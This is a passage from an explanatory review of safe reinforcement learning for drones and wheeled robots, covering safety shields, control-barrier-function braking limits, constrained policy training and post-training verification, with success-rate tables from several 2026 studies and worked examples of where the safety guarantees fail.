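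These figures measure how much freedom the shield allowed, and the results do not compare collisions or distances from the walls. The extra freedom is safe only if the prediction is right. The predicted range extends three standard deviations either side of the mean. Even if the disturbances follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, any one coordinate would leave this range on about 0.27% of steps, or about once every seven seconds at 50 steps per second. One such step would not necessarily cause a crash, but the guarantee does not cover it. The method also does not cover a sudden push from a person.

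The experiment also avoided most of the errors in the margin calculation. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, and inside the canyon its target moved only 5 cm at a time, at most once every ten seconds. The learned controller was trained to imitate the backup controller instead of maximising a reward, so the flights are much better evidence about the shield than about reinforcement learning.

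### Moving obstacles inside an arena

Mestres and colleagues flew the same type of drone without a shield, using a policy trained with constrained learning. Each training update stays as close as possible to PPO's while keeping the estimated cost within a limit. The drone had to hover at a target that changed every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others headed towards it. The constraint was to stay at least 0.1 m from every obstacle and from the edge of the arena.

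The real drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena without any further training. The paper gives no number of flights or violation rate, so the tests show that the transfer can work but not how reliably. At 2 m/s, a delay of 0.05 seconds would use up the whole 0.1 m margin. With the drone's discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical bound guarantees nothing over 1,000 steps.

### Fast flight through clutter

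Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed hardware results in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*. Their quadrotor detects obstacles with a depth camera, and its policy issues 100 commands per second. A shield based on a control barrier function then changes each unsafe command as little as possible.

The shield uses the function B = d² − r², where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle point the camera has detected and r is a safety radius. Because the drone cannot change its speed instantly, the rule limits its acceleration:

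B″ + α₁B′ + α₀B ≥ 0,

where B′ and B″ are the first and second rates of change of B, and α₁ and α₀ are settings that the designer tunes. Suppose both settings are 4, r is 0.5 m and the drone flies straight at an obstacle at 5 m/s. At a distance of 10 m, it may still accelerate by up to 2.5 m/s². At 5 m, it must brake at 5.1 m/s² or more. At 9 m/s, the required braking at 5 m rises to 9.9 m/s², and the guarantee fails if the motors cannot provide it.

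Zhang and colleagues measured the shield's effect in simulation, with 400 flights for each entry. A flight succeeded if the drone reached the goal without a collision.

| Target speed | Success without the shield | Success with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% |

The shield intervened on 13% of steps in complex simulated scenes. Each calculation took about 0.09 milliseconds on average, far less than with the Gaussian-process shield. The shield helped at every speed, but more than half the flights at 9 m/s still failed. The shield's calculation, which the paper describes as provably safe, therefore did not make the whole system reliable. At 3 m/s, drones got stuck more often than they crashed, according to the paper.

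The real-world tests used a 15 m indoor course with four levels of clutter and ten flights for each combination of clutter and speed. At 5 m/s, 39 of 40 flights succeeded. At 7 m/s, 37 of 40 did, with success rates of 90% and 80% on the two hardest courses. In a separate simulated benchmark, the drone succeeded in 74% of flights at 7 m/s, but those flights were about 60 m long. If the risk were spread evenly along the route, that would correspond to a success rate of about 93% over 15 m, almost exactly the real result at 7 m/s. The courses differed in other ways, so the match may be a coincidence.

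Even after ten successes in ten flights, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The indoor tests also compared the full system with a conventional planner, so they do not show how much the shield contributed on the real drone.

The policy had trained only among fixed obstacles. It succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles, and in all ten real flights with a single obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s. Most failures occurred when an obstacle approached from outside the camera's view, where the shield could not detect it.

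### Checking a policy after training

Test flights sample what a policy does. Verification tries to prove a property of the trained network for a whole set of situations at once. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, divide such checks into two kinds:

- A step-wise check asks whether the network could choose an unsafe action in a given situation, such as driving forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor error up to a stated size.
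- A multi-step check starts from a set of states and computes every action that the network might choose there, then every state that could follow, and repeats this for a set number of steps. If none of the resulting sets touches the forbidden region, no run from the starting set can enter it within that time.

Both checks cover combinations of positions and sensor errors that test episodes may never produce. The multi-step check also needs a model of how the vehicle moves, and its result holds only for that model.

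He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, used a step-wise check. Their method, VIA, trains a robot with a limit on its average cost over the worst episodes, which gives rare, high-cost episodes more weight than an ordinary average does. The earlier drone, with 100 violations on one flight in a hundred, averages 1 violation per flight over all flights but 100 over the worst 1%.

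After training, the check bounds every action the policy could choose at a state if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. The verified share is the percentage of evaluated states at which all these actions stay within the safety margins. The table shows four of the seven methods in the simulated tests.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average cost | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
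| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO, limits average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| TD3, no safety constraint | 76.7% | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| CVaR-CPO, limits worst-case average | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |

RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower verified share, so the check adds information beyond the cost. A policy with a high share can still be unsafe. Plain TD3 had the second-highest share of all seven methods but collided in 15% of runs. A few bad decisions can cause a crash while barely changing a percentage taken over all states. In TD3's runs that ended in a collision, 85% of states passed the check, compared with 99% in its successful runs.

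He et al. attribute VIA's verified share to its focus on the worst episodes. Their results make this doubtful, since CVaR-CPO has the same focus and the lowest verified share. VIA is built on TD3, which may explain more of the difference. He et al. also ran VIA on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and report that it transferred successfully.

### Where verification breaks down

Multi-step checks usually compute sets that are somewhat too large, because exact sets take too much computation. The excess can grow with every step. Suppose a robot is 4 to 6 m from a wall. At each step it measures the distance, with an error of up to 0.2 m, and moves half the measured distance towards the wall. A crude calculation bounds the position and the movement separately, without accounting for the fact that a robot farther away also moves farther.

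| Step | True range of distances | Crude bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 6 m | 4 to 6 m |
| 1 | 1.9 to 3.1 m | 0.9 to 4.1 m |
| 2 | 0.85 to 1.65 m | −1.25 to 3.75 m |

After two steps, the crude bounds include a collision, although the robot is still at least 0.85 m from the wall. Better methods track how position and movement depend on each other, or split the starting range into smaller parts. Splitting it in two narrows the bounds after the first step to 1.4–3.6 m. But each added coordinate multiplies the number of parts, just as it multiplies the number of states in a grid.

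Even a single decision can be hard to verify. Exact verification of common types of neural network is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding every unsafe input can take even longer. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found about 91% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

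Policies with memory are also harder to verify, because their actions depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. A verifier that allows for every possible memory state includes some that no real flight could produce, so it may raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' drone policy has memory and takes in 6,000 depth values at each step, far more inputs than He and colleagues' networks, which were kept compact to make verification practical. For a policy like this, test flights remain the main evidence of safety.
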